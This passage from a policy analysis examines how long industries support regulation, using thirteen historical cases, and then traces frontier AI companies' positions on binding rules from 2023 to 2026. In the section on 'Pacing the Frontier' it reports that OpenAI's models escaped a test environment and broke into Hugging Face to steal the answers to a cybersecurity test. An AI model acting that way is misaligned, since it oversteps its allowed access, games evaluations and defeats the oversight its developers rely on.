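| Technology firms, privacy | Sept 2018 | None | None | – | – | 7 years 3 months+ | They still want one national law |
| Equipment and refrigerant makers, HFCs | By Feb 2018 | Dec 2020 | None | 2 years 10 months | Almost 6 years+ | Almost 9 years+ | They had invested in newer products |
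| Chemical makers | Feb 2009 | June 2016 | March 2026 | 7 years 4 months | 9 years 8 months | 17 years | The new law began to restrict products |
| Broadcasters | Nov 1925 | Feb 1927 | None | 1 year 3 months | 14–16 years (NBC only) | 17 years+ | Licensing protected established stations |
| DuPont, CFCs | Sept 1986 | Nov 1990 | None | 4 years 2 months | 24 years+ | 28 years+ | It could sell substitutes |
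| Airlines, routes and fares | About 1936 | June 1938 | By 1977 | 2 years | 39 years | 41 years | The largest airline wanted new routes |
| Investment funds | Spring 1940 | Aug 1940 | None | A few months | 86 years+ | 86 years+ | The law reassured customers |
| Securities dealers | 1935 | June 1938 | None | 3 years | 88 years+ | 91 years+ | They helped to run the system |
| Aircraft makers and airlines, certification | 1921 | May 1926 | None | Just under 5 years | 100 years+ | 105 years+ | Buyers everywhere rely on the certificate |

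### How much thirteen cases can prove

The median window is the chemical makers', at 17 years. The true median is probably higher, because three of the six shorter windows are still open and may outlast it. But the median also depends on some close judgment calls. If the American Chemistry Council's support ended in 2010, when it opposed the first reform bill, and Coinbase's ended in January 2026, the median falls to almost 9 years.

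Eight of the thirteen requests led to a statute, after waits that ranged from a few months to more than seven years, with a median of about 3 years. If the other five are counted as longer waits than any of these, the median rises to just under 5 years.

No body that asked for one of the eight laws attacked it quickly. The fastest was the American Chemistry Council, which first sued over rules under the 2016 law about eight years after it passed. (The HFC law is not yet six years old.)

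Support also seems to last longer when a law follows. Every window that produced a statute has lasted almost nine years or more, while none of the other five has reached eight. This doesn't show that passing a law preserves support, because four of those five windows date from 2018 or later and have not had time to last longer. An industry that changes its mind within months is also unlikely to get a statute in the first place.

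The cases are not independent either. Chemours, which asked for the HFC law, inherited DuPont's refrigerants business, and the funds and the dealers were both responding to the crash of 1929. Some windows are for a single firm and others are for a trade body with hundreds of members. The thirteen cases show that support can last three years or a century, but they are not enough to estimate how long it will last in the next industry.

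### What had changed by the time support ended

Setting aside FTX, which went bankrupt, four of the windows closed because the industry changed its mind, and Coinbase's may have too. Several explanations are possible, and the record allows a rough check of each.

| Window and year of closing | Rivalry had changed | Threat of harsher rules had faded | Friendlier government | Public attention had faded | The rule was costly, or soon would be |
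|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines (United), 1977 | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Monsanto, 1992 | Unclear | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Chemical makers, 2026 | No | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Railways, 2026 | No | No | No | Probably | Yes |
| Coinbase, 2026 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |

Cost is the only one of the five conditions present in all five closings. This is weaker evidence than it looks. If each condition were present in half of all windows by chance, a given condition would appear in all five closings only one time in 32, but at least one of the five conditions would do so about one time in seven.

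There is also a danger of circular reasoning. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) quotes the economist Roger Noll's warning that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Similarly, anyone who asks why a firm attacked a rule will nearly always find that the rule cost it something.

The windows that stayed open are a better test of the cost explanation. Aircraft makers and fund managers bore real costs from the start, but neither turned against its law. In return, both gained customers' trust in the whole industry, which no firm could provide for itself. The railways would have gained much less from a two-person crew rule, because few of their customers choose a railway for its safety. Cost probably ends support only where the rule gives the firm little in return.

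### Competition

In 2002 the chemical company Syngenta sued the EPA for failing to ban a pesticide. Syngenta had once held the patent on it and been its only seller. Perlman (2019) argues in *For Safety or Profit?* that this was normal business strategy. When a patent expires, other companies can sell cheap copies, and a ban on the old product stops those copies from competing with the inventor's newer, patented one.

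A company's interest in a ban can reverse when its patent expires. In an invented example, a pesticide earns its maker 20 a year under patent and 3 a year once copies are on sale. If the pesticide were banned, enough farmers would switch to the maker's newer product to earn the company 8 a year. A ban would therefore cost the company 12 a year during the patent and earn it an extra 5 a year afterwards, although the pesticide is no more dangerous than before.

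Perlman built a formal model of when firms would want stricter standards on their own products, then tested it on American limits for pesticide residue in food. According to Lab Manager's *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains*, the data covered changes to these limits from 1996 to 2015. After Perlman accounted for each pesticide's main safety characteristics, the companies' financial interests still explained a significant part of the changes. The limits routinely became stricter on older, less lucrative products. In public petitions to the regulator, companies asked for stricter limits on their own less profitable pesticides. Perlman also read decades of congressional testimony and found that innovative companies had sought regulatory institutions that made it easier to remove generic competitors.

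This is good evidence that rivalry can lead companies to ask for regulation, and it fits DuPont's change of mind over CFCs and the refrigerant makers' defence of limits on older HFCs. It is weaker evidence about how support ends. A pesticide maker that wants one product banned has not accepted duties on its new products, and those products' patents will expire too. Rivalry may therefore produce a series of narrow requests instead of lasting support for a law.

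Of the thirteen windows, only the airlines' clearly closed because of competition, when United turned against route limits. Competition also divided the crypto industry in January 2026, but Coinbase's dispute was mainly with the banks.

### Capture

The best-known account of how regulators age is political scientist Marver Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). In the first stage, gestation, organised groups press for a law. In its youth, the agency is aggressive and in the public eye. As public interest fades, it settles into routine and needs the industry's help to defend its budget. In old age, it protects the status quo and falls behind with its work, until a scandal or a new law revives it.

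If Bernstein was right, industry support should grow with time, the opposite of a closing window, because firms would resist a young agency and come to like an old one. Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who would soon be attorney general, predicted this in 1892, five years after Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate railways. He advised a railway president not to seek the commission's repeal. The wise course, he wrote, was "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it", because it satisfied public demand for supervision and would increasingly take the railways' view.

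Later studies have cast doubt on the life cycle theory. *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity* followed eight agencies over their whole lives and found that they did not necessarily lose political support, grow more rigid or become more captured. Weingast (1978), in *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture*, proposed a reversible cycle, in which politicians serve an industry when nobody else votes on the issue but can turn the agency against it again when a public movement returns.

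Weingast tested this idea on the budgets of agencies in five fields: consumer products, workplace safety, trade practices, food and drugs, and nuclear power. Serving scattered consumers costs an agency more than serving a few organised firms, so its budget should indicate which group Congress wants it to serve. The reversible cycle fitted the budgets best in four fields, but no theory fitted the Food and Drug Administration's. Weingast called the results tentative, and a budget is an indirect measure of whom an agency serves.

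Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose capture far too easily. They quote Olney's letter and point out that it records one lawyer's prediction, not what the commission later did. In their definition, regulatory capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should do three things:

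1. Say what the public interest is, in a form that evidence could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of the change.

Few famous cases pass this test. Hazlett treats the Federal Radio Commission's refusal to widen the broadcasting band in 1927 as a favour to established stations. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report a study that found essentially no evidence that broadcasters had pressed for the decision improperly. Every major interest group, including listeners, supported it. This weakens Hazlett's case, though the stations had no need to lobby for a decision with such wide support. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which refused every new scheduled airline for decades, comes closest to passing, but Moss and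 Carpenter have doubts even about that case.

Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture from strong capture, which matters for judging a long window. Suppose a law brings benefits of 100 and costs of 60, and industry influence reduces the benefits by 20. The public is still 20 better off than with no law, so the capture is weak. If influence reduced the benefits by 50, the public would be 10 worse off than with no law, and the capture would be strong. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare. An industry might defend either law for decades, so lasting support does not show that a law works well.

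Where capture occurs, it probably prolongs support. The airlines defended route limits for about forty years while the board kept newcomers out. The American Chemistry Council did not campaign against the 2016 law while one of its former officials was helping to carry it out, but it sued when a less friendly EPA began writing strict rules. Aircraft makers have been content with a system in which they do much of the checking. None of these cases fully meets the three-part test, but they all support the same conclusion.

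Moss and Carpenter also describe "corrosive" capture, in which firms press a regulator to do less. They think it is now much more common than the older kind, in which firms use rules to keep competitors out. A firm that campaigns to weaken a duty has already stopped supporting it, so corrosive capture cannot explain why support ends. But if fewer modern laws protect established firms from newcomers, those firms have less reason to defend the laws. Support for a modern safety law may then end sooner than the airlines' 41 years suggests.

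### Market maturation

An industry matures as its products change less and a few established firms replace many new ones. This could make rules easier to accept, since firms know what they are making and can spread the cost of compliance over large sales, but it could also make firms strong enough to resist them.

The thirteen windows do not support either view. Aviation was young in 1921 and became one of the world's most concentrated industries without turning against certification. Monsanto's biotechnology business was also young when it asked for rules, but it had changed its position within six years. Chemical makers and railways were already mature when they asked for rules, and their support lasted 17 and 3 years respectively.

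The cost of a rule may depend more on the stage of the product than on the age of the industry. Monsanto had little to lose from rules in 1986 but much more in 1992, when a launch was approaching. The HFC rules were cheap again for equipment makers in 2026, whose products already complied. If this is right, industry support for regulation should be weakest around the time of the first big sales. But aircraft makers were already selling planes when they asked for certification, so the pattern doesn't always hold.

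Bernstein's 1961 article *The Regulatory Process* points to a different advantage of regulating early. Bernstein argued that when a technology is new and changing quickly, it is hard to tell regulating an industry from promoting it. He also argued that in safety regulation the agency and the firm tend to want the same thing, because "No firm wants to construct an unsafe nuclear reactor". Both points fit American aviation, whose first regulator had a duty to promote flying. Bernstein offered them as impressions, and he complained in the same article that hardly anyone had studied regulation empirically.

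Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that early laws do harm by entrenching established firms and fixing rules before anyone knows how a technology will develop. If so, firms should become more attached to an early law as they mature under it, as the radio stations that received free frequencies in 1927 did.

The evidence that maturity gives firms the strength to refuse comes mainly from Coinbase, and in that case the effect of maturity is hard to separate from the effect of the change of US president in 2025.

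### Public attention, state law and elections

Anthony Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) describes how public interest in a problem rises and falls. Experts know of the problem before the public does. Then some event alarms people, and they become enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. Interest declines once they learn what a solution would cost, and the issue then gets only occasional attention for a long time. An industry that asks for rules to calm an alarmed public will probably lose interest in them as public interest declines.

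The railways best fit the account that industry support fades with public attention. Their trade body turned against the safety bill as attention to the East Palestine derailment declined. But by then the bill was also closer to passing, which gave the railways more reason to oppose it. Public attention to the crash of 1929 and to the stunt pilots of the 1920s faded long ago, yet industry support for the laws that followed did not. A decline in attention may weaken an industry's request for a law that has not yet passed, but it has not been enough to turn an industry against an established law.

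The threat of state law may also keep an industry's support in place. The 2016 chemicals law limited what states could do, and the industry's attacks came later, which is consistent with this explanation. In privacy, the spread of mild state laws made companies less willing to accept a strict federal bill, but they kept asking for a federal law. Companies can sometimes anticipate state rules. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, traced 602 state policies over seven decades and found that, from 1950 to 2000, proximity was the best predictor of how a policy spread, so a law in a neighboring state was a warning. Since 1990 a state's political leaning has also predicted whether it introduces partisan laws. A company may therefore now face strict rules in some states and none in others, which gives it a reason to keep asking Congress for one standard.

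Elections seem to affect when a firm acts on reasons it already has. The chemical makers pressed for amendments when a sympathetic Congress was drafting them, and Coinbase rejected a bill once regulators no longer threatened the company. A new government can also change enforcement. Moss and Carpenter cite research by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer on responses to mining accidents, which found that political appointees measurably changed what the mine safety agency did, beyond the effect of industry influence.

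Still, support for aircraft certification has outlasted every change of party in the White House since 1926, and the railways attacked their bill after a Republican president had endorsed it. An election can make it easier for a firm to oppose regulation, but the firm must already want to.

### Satisfaction, or just silence?

An industry may stop campaigning once it gets what it asked for. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist W. Kip Viscusi on limits for cotton dust, which damages textile workers' lungs. Viscusi observed in 1992 that once the large firms met the limits, they no longer pressed for changes. He presumed that the cost of compliance kept newcomers out. The equipment makers similarly defended the HFC rules after they had paid for new production lines.

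Carpenter and Moss reply that a stable rule might have other causes. The public may support it, or a campaign against it may not be worth the effort because federal law is hard to change. The same objection applies to the longest windows in the first table, because an industry that privately dislikes a law but sees no chance of changing it still counts as a supporter.

The funds and the dealers are the most likely examples of this. Ratner wrote in *The SEC* in 1971, when the agency was 37 years old, that it probably had the best reputation of any federal regulator among both businesses and disinterested observers. The laws it administered had changed little since 1940. This is some evidence of real satisfaction, at least for the first three decades.

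### What happens to a law when the industry turns against it

A law does not disappear when its industry turns against it. In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik (2008) followed several reforms that served the general public and had no powerful interest group behind them. Some lasted, while others quietly eroded after they passed. According to *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008), those that changed institutions or the way government makes policy were the most likely to last. Kelman led one of the six reforms in the book, a change in federal purchasing in the 1990s, so he had reason to favor its conclusions.

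A reform is also easier to undo when its costs come before its benefits. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. People had to start paying premiums at once for benefits that would come later, as the IBM Center for The Business of Government recounts, and their protests led Congress to repeal the expansion. Safety rules have the same weakness, because firms pay for compliance now and the accidents the rules prevent are hard to see. Kamarck, in *Reinventing Reform*, a review of Patashnik's book, adds that the leaders who pass a reform have often left office by the time it produces results. The 2016 chemicals law took effect so slowly that its sponsors had few results to show when the industry first attacked it.

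Patashnik also found that a large reform breaks up old interest groups and can create new alliances. For a safety law, those alliances might include companies that have invested in complying with it. Institutional changes can also protect a reform. As part of airline deregulation, Congress closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, so airlines that regretted losing their protected routes had no agency to ask for them back. The chemicals law is more vulnerable to reversal because Congress must keep renewing the EPA's fees.

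The economist Zach Freitas-Groff has measured how long policies last, using more than 800 state policies that Americans voted on in referendums since 1900, all decided within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A proposal that wins 51% is much like one that wins 49%, so any large difference in what happens later is probably due to passing. A hundred years after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. States adopted many of the failed policies in the first few decades after the vote, and then the gap narrowed more slowly.

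Freitas-Groff's explanation for why policies last is that people stop paying attention once the vote is over. Policies that drew more interest were less likely to last, while policies did not seem to create their own support and voters did not seem to change their minds. The fading attention in Downs's cycle therefore protects existing laws as well as weakening the case for new ones.

An industry that has turned against a safety law rarely loses interest in it, so the law may be less secure than the average referendum result. Federal statutes may also differ from state referendums. In a smaller set of bills in Congress, Freitas-Groff found that those that failed often passed later in a weaker form. If Congress misses one chance to legislate, it may therefore be more likely to pass a weaker law later than to pass none.

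## When have frontier AI companies supported binding rules, and when have they opposed them?

Frontier AI has no long-established trade body like the Association of American Railroads, so each company's position has to be dated separately. The four companies that matter most are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (which owns Google DeepMind) and Meta. OpenAI asked Congress for licensing in 2023, opposed government approval of new models in 2025 and backed compulsory audits in 2026. Anthropic has asked for binding rules throughout, though not always the same ones. Google and Meta have mostly accepted regulation in principle and resisted particular duties. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on frontier models.

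### Altman asks for a licence

On 16 May 2023 Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to name two or three rules he would adopt. Altman proposed a new agency to license the most capable models, safety tests that a model must pass before release, and independent audits. He wanted to spare small companies and open-source projects. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, published a similar licensing proposal nine days later. Google told the Commerce Department in June that it preferred to let existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields.

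OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than six months earlier. In March, thousands of people had signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training larger models for six months. Licensing would have reassured the public, and OpenAI could easily have afforded a licence. It would have done little to keep out newcomers, because Altman wanted to exempt them.

The request also carried little risk for OpenAI, because Congress had no licensing bill to pass. OpenAI was less keen on rules in Europe, where lawmakers were considering a bill. In 2022 it had urged European officials not to class general-purpose systems as high-risk, according to documents that TIME published in June 2023. Eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the proposed law, but took the remark back within days.

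Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the same Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that new AI models, like cars and aeroplanes, should have to pass safety tests, some run by outsiders, before release.

### California writes a bill

The first serious American bill on frontier models was California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. The bill would have required testing and audits, two of the three things Altman had asked for, but not a licence.

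OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill would slow progress and drive engineers out of the state, and that such rules should be left to the federal government. Google and Meta also opposed it. Elon Musk, who owned a rival company, xAI, supported it. Anthropic offered its support only if the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, changed it, chiefly by limiting the state's power to sue before any harm had happened. Wiener accepted many of the changes, and on 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

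OpenAI's preference for federal law was consistent with Altman's testimony, in which he had asked for a federal agency. But the federal bills it endorsed that summer dealt with research, education and a government testing institute, and none would have required a developer to test anything. OpenAI had opposed a bill containing much of what it had requested and had offered no binding alternative, which is enough to end a period of support for binding rules.

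No accident or scandal came before this change. A simpler explanation than growing competition is that a rule was close to taking effect, which is also when Monsanto and the railways lost interest in rules. Meta did release a free model in July 2024 that came close to the best paid ones, but SB 1047 would have bound Meta as well.

### Anthropic's eighteen months

On 31 October 2024, a month after the veto, Anthropic published *The Case for Targeted Regulation*. It urged governments to act within eighteen months, while they could still prevent harm instead of reacting to it, and named cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons among the dangers. Anthropic wanted a modest law that would require companies to publish their safety policies and give governments some way to check that companies followed them. It preferred a federal law but doubted that Congress would act fast enough, so it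 accepted state laws as a backstop.

This was a smaller request than the compulsory testing Amodei had proposed in 2023. He explained in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. He argued that a law written too early might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, while transparency would produce the evidence for a better law later.

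The eighteen months ended in late April 2026. By then, California and New York had passed transparency laws, and Anthropic was backing a third, SB 315, in Illinois. In the European Union, duties on makers of general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, under an act passed before the warning. Congress had passed no comparable law. President Trump had revoked an order by President Biden requiring developers to report safety tests to the government, and in December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

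On 7 April 2026, three weeks before the deadline, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software. Some of the flaws had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic had been roughly right about when one of the dangers it warned of would arrive. By then, governments in the United States had mostly required companies only to publish documents.

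### The 2025 requests for pre-emption

In February 2025 the White House asked for comments on its plan for AI, and the companies replied in March. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills before state legislatures and asked for relief from state laws, offering voluntary cooperation with federal testers in return. Google wanted national rules that would override state ones, and Meta also warned against a patchwork of state laws. None of these requests marks the start of a period of support for regulation, because none asked for binding duties on the company that made it.

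In 2023 Altman asked the Senate for tests, under a federal agency, that a model must pass before release. On 8 May 2025 he told the Senate that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. OpenAI had changed its mind about whether models should need approval before release. A dislike of state law cannot explain the change, because both statements concerned federal rules.

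Two things had changed since 2023. Trump's election had removed most of the threat of a strict federal law, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a free model that nearly matched OpenAI's best reasoning model. OpenAI's submission to the White House cited DeepSeek as evidence that America's lead was narrow. Competition with China was real, though it was also a convenient argument for a company that wanted fewer rules.

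On 22 May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ban in *The New York Times* and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

Wiener had meanwhile written a milder bill, SB 53, which required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but did not require audits. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, and Newsom signed it three weeks later. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies that followed certain federal or European arrangements as already complying with state rules. Anthropic had published its own safety policy since 2023, so the law required little change from it, and its endorsement is weaker evidence that it believed in binding rules than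 its qualified support for SB 1047. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December.

### Three models for a regulator

In January 2026 Amodei was still asking mainly for transparency rules and limits on chip exports to China, Semafor reported. In June he wrote that transparency was no longer enough. Within about five weeks that summer, Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulating frontier models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the three plans.

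| Proposal | Modelled on | How it would work | Binding from the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The FAA, which certifies aircraft | Outside experts test models for four kinds of danger, and the government can block a release | Yes |
| Altman | The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites | A US-led forum certifies countries and companies, and those that refuse lose access to models and markets | Only through that access |
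| Hassabis | FINRA, which polices securities dealers | The industry pays for a standards body under federal oversight | No, but reviews could become compulsory |

Only Amodei's plan was plainly a request for a binding law. It covered the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under the plan, the government could test models itself or inspect and authorise private testers.

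Amodei gave Claude Mythos as the clearest reason for the change, but the companies also had a second reason, because Washington had begun to restrict models without a statute. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Without a new law, companies faced orders that nobody could predict, so a statute with defined grounds for blocking a model may have looked preferable. Amodei's plan included protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

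Public concern, official intervention and the three proposals all came within a few months, so the timing doesn't show whether the companies believed in regulation or were protecting themselves. They may also have wanted to put rivals at a disadvantage, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams that certification would require. Critics told Axios they feared regulatory capture.

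### "Pacing the Frontier" and Zuckerberg's dissent

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", and OpenAI stopped training the unreleased model involved.

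A week later, staff at the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which 1,224 people signed. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down.

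According to Axios, the signers said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone. Executives who would pay for a precaution if their competitors had to pay too have the same motive. But the statement did not begin a period of company support for binding rules, because a request for research into pacing puts no duty on anybody and staff cannot commit their employers. Altman went further than most employers would, telling reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

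Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed in *The Wall Street Journal*. According to Semafor's summary, he argued that a few institutions should not control superintelligence and was surprised by how much of the debate was "filled with doom". Meta's chief scientist had signed the statement. Meta had opposed SB 1047, and in July 2025 it had refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed. Zuckerberg's article was consistent with Meta's earlier position, since the company has never publicly asked for binding rules on its own frontier models.

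### September: audits, stalled talks and an accord

On 12 September Amodei called for companies to slow the improvement of their models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he said two things had convinced him. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, as models helped to build their successors. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) identifies the other as the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei still thought the 2023 letter asking for a pause had been premature, because the models of that time were too weak to act independently. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that leaders of other large AI companies added their support over the following days.

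Three days after the essay, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told members of Congress that the company supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including independent audits of the largest developers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement of this kind. That is true of bills, but Altman had asked for independent audits in 2023, along with two other measures. OpenAI had now returned to the audit request but not the other two, sixteen months after Altman told the Senate that government approval would be disastrous.

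The companies still disagreed about the bill in the Senate. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of talks between Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, while Anthropic was sceptical of them. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that Democrats and safety groups said the talks might let the industry police itself.

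Senator Kennedy, whose question prompted Altman's request in 2023, now proposed a "kill switch" that the companies would control. He said passing a broader AI bill before the midterm elections "would be impossible" (Everett and Gold, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026). On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled and that the committee would not act before the election.

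On the same day, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

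Zuckerberg spoke in favour of audits at the signing and said the public needed confidence that the technology worked as intended. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering making the accord binding. Meta's signature shows that it would accept audits it could later abandon, but not that it would accept audits required by law.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

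On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of Anthropic's own bill, which the company had been showing to members of Congress. A spokesperson said the draft represented proposals Anthropic had been making since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft was weaker than Amodei's June essay in two respects.

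| | Amodei's essay, June 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | The government tests models, or authorises and inspects private testers | Testers register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Blocking a model | The government can block a model that presents unacceptable risks | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court of an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |

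Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill put the company's business interests first. Developers could choose the least demanding tester. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to weigh the harm to its developer and users, but the draft didn't require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale. The Commerce Department could never set standards for testers, so only Congress could make the rules stricter. Hashim also praised the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape control.

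The limits on the government make sense for a company whose models officials had taken off the market that summer, but they would also protect a company whose model really was dangerous. Anthropic said it would rewrite its wording on pre-emption, which it called "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

Anthropic still supported binding rules when it proposed a weak one, since its draft made outside testing compulsory, which no federal law did. The leaked draft shows how much weaker a company's request can be in a legal text than in a public essay.

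### The November proposals

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a plan for limiting AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements for a federal law:

1. Companies assess the risks of new models.
2. Outsiders test the models and audit the companies.
3. Evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from fully taking over its own improvement.
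5. Government and industry control the pace of progress at the frontier.

The fourth and fifth go well beyond anything a leading AI company had asked Congress for in 2023. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The day before, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the progress of its Gemini model.

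A voluntary delay is costly, so it is some evidence that Anthropic believes the danger is real. It would also make complying with a later legal limit cheaper for Anthropic than for a company that had not prepared.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wanted AI companies to agree on the limits and to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Such an agreement is self-regulation unless a law enforces it, whereas Anthropic was asking Congress that day for a binding limit.

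### Election money on both sides

Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Much of the money came from the investor Andreessen Horowitz, which also funded the crypto industry's super PAC, and from Brockman and his wife. The group favours one national standard for AI over state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

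Meta committed $65 million to its own groups to support industry-friendly candidates in state elections. By contrast, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. In June, Amodei also promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's legislative proposals.

Brockman gave as an individual, so his donations do not establish OpenAI's position. But when he and another executive signed OpenAI's call for limits in November 2026, he had already paid for a campaign against the author of a mild state safety law. The two positions are compatible only if he objected to state rules and not to rules in general.

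### Which companies would leave stricter state laws standing?

The companies' records on state law are the clearest test of what they support. A company that wants safety rules for their own sake has no strong reason to stop states from going further than federal law, but one that mainly wants to escape state law will insist on a federal law that bars stricter state rules.

| Company | Record on state laws | Position on federal pre-emption |
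|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supported SB 1047 with reservations, then SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | Opposed the 2025 ban on state AI laws, but its October 2026 draft would override SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 |
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047; has since backed some state legislation | Asked for relief from state laws in 2025; backs the audits in a bill whose July text overrode state rules on audits |
| Google | Opposed SB 1047 | Asked for pre-emption in 2025 |
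| Meta | Opposed SB 1047 and funds state candidates friendly to the industry | Has argued against a patchwork of state laws |

Anthropic is the only one of the four that campaigned for state safety laws before they passed. There was no federal alternative at the time, and the federal law it later drafted would displace the state laws it had helped to pass. A company could honestly prefer strict national rules to weaker state ones, but the leaked text would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act would not do, according to Hashim. On the evidence so far, no frontier company has backed a federal bill that lets states be stricter on the same subjects.

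Since 19 November, the sponsors' outline of the FRONTIER Act has proposed a federal floor that states could exceed. None of the five elements Amodei published eleven days later was about state law. If OpenAI or Anthropic endorsed the floor, it would be hard to argue that the company's main aim was to escape state law.

### One window or several?

| Company | Window opened | Window closed | Length of support |
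|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first | May 2023 | August 2024, or May 2025 | 1 year 3 months, or 2 years |
| OpenAI, second | September 2026 | Still open | Under 3 months so far |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Still open | 3 years 4 months so far |
| Google | Summer 2026, if Hassabis's plan counts | Still open | A few months so far |
| Meta | Never | – | – |

OpenAI has had two periods of support for binding rules. The later end date for the first is safer, because in August 2024 OpenAI could still say that it objected only to a state law. CBS News notes that OpenAI had backed state legislation before September 2026, so the second period may have begun somewhat earlier. Anthropic has had one long period of support, but the rules it wanted changed from testing to transparency and back to testing. Google's period of support depends on counting a body whose reviews would start as voluntary.

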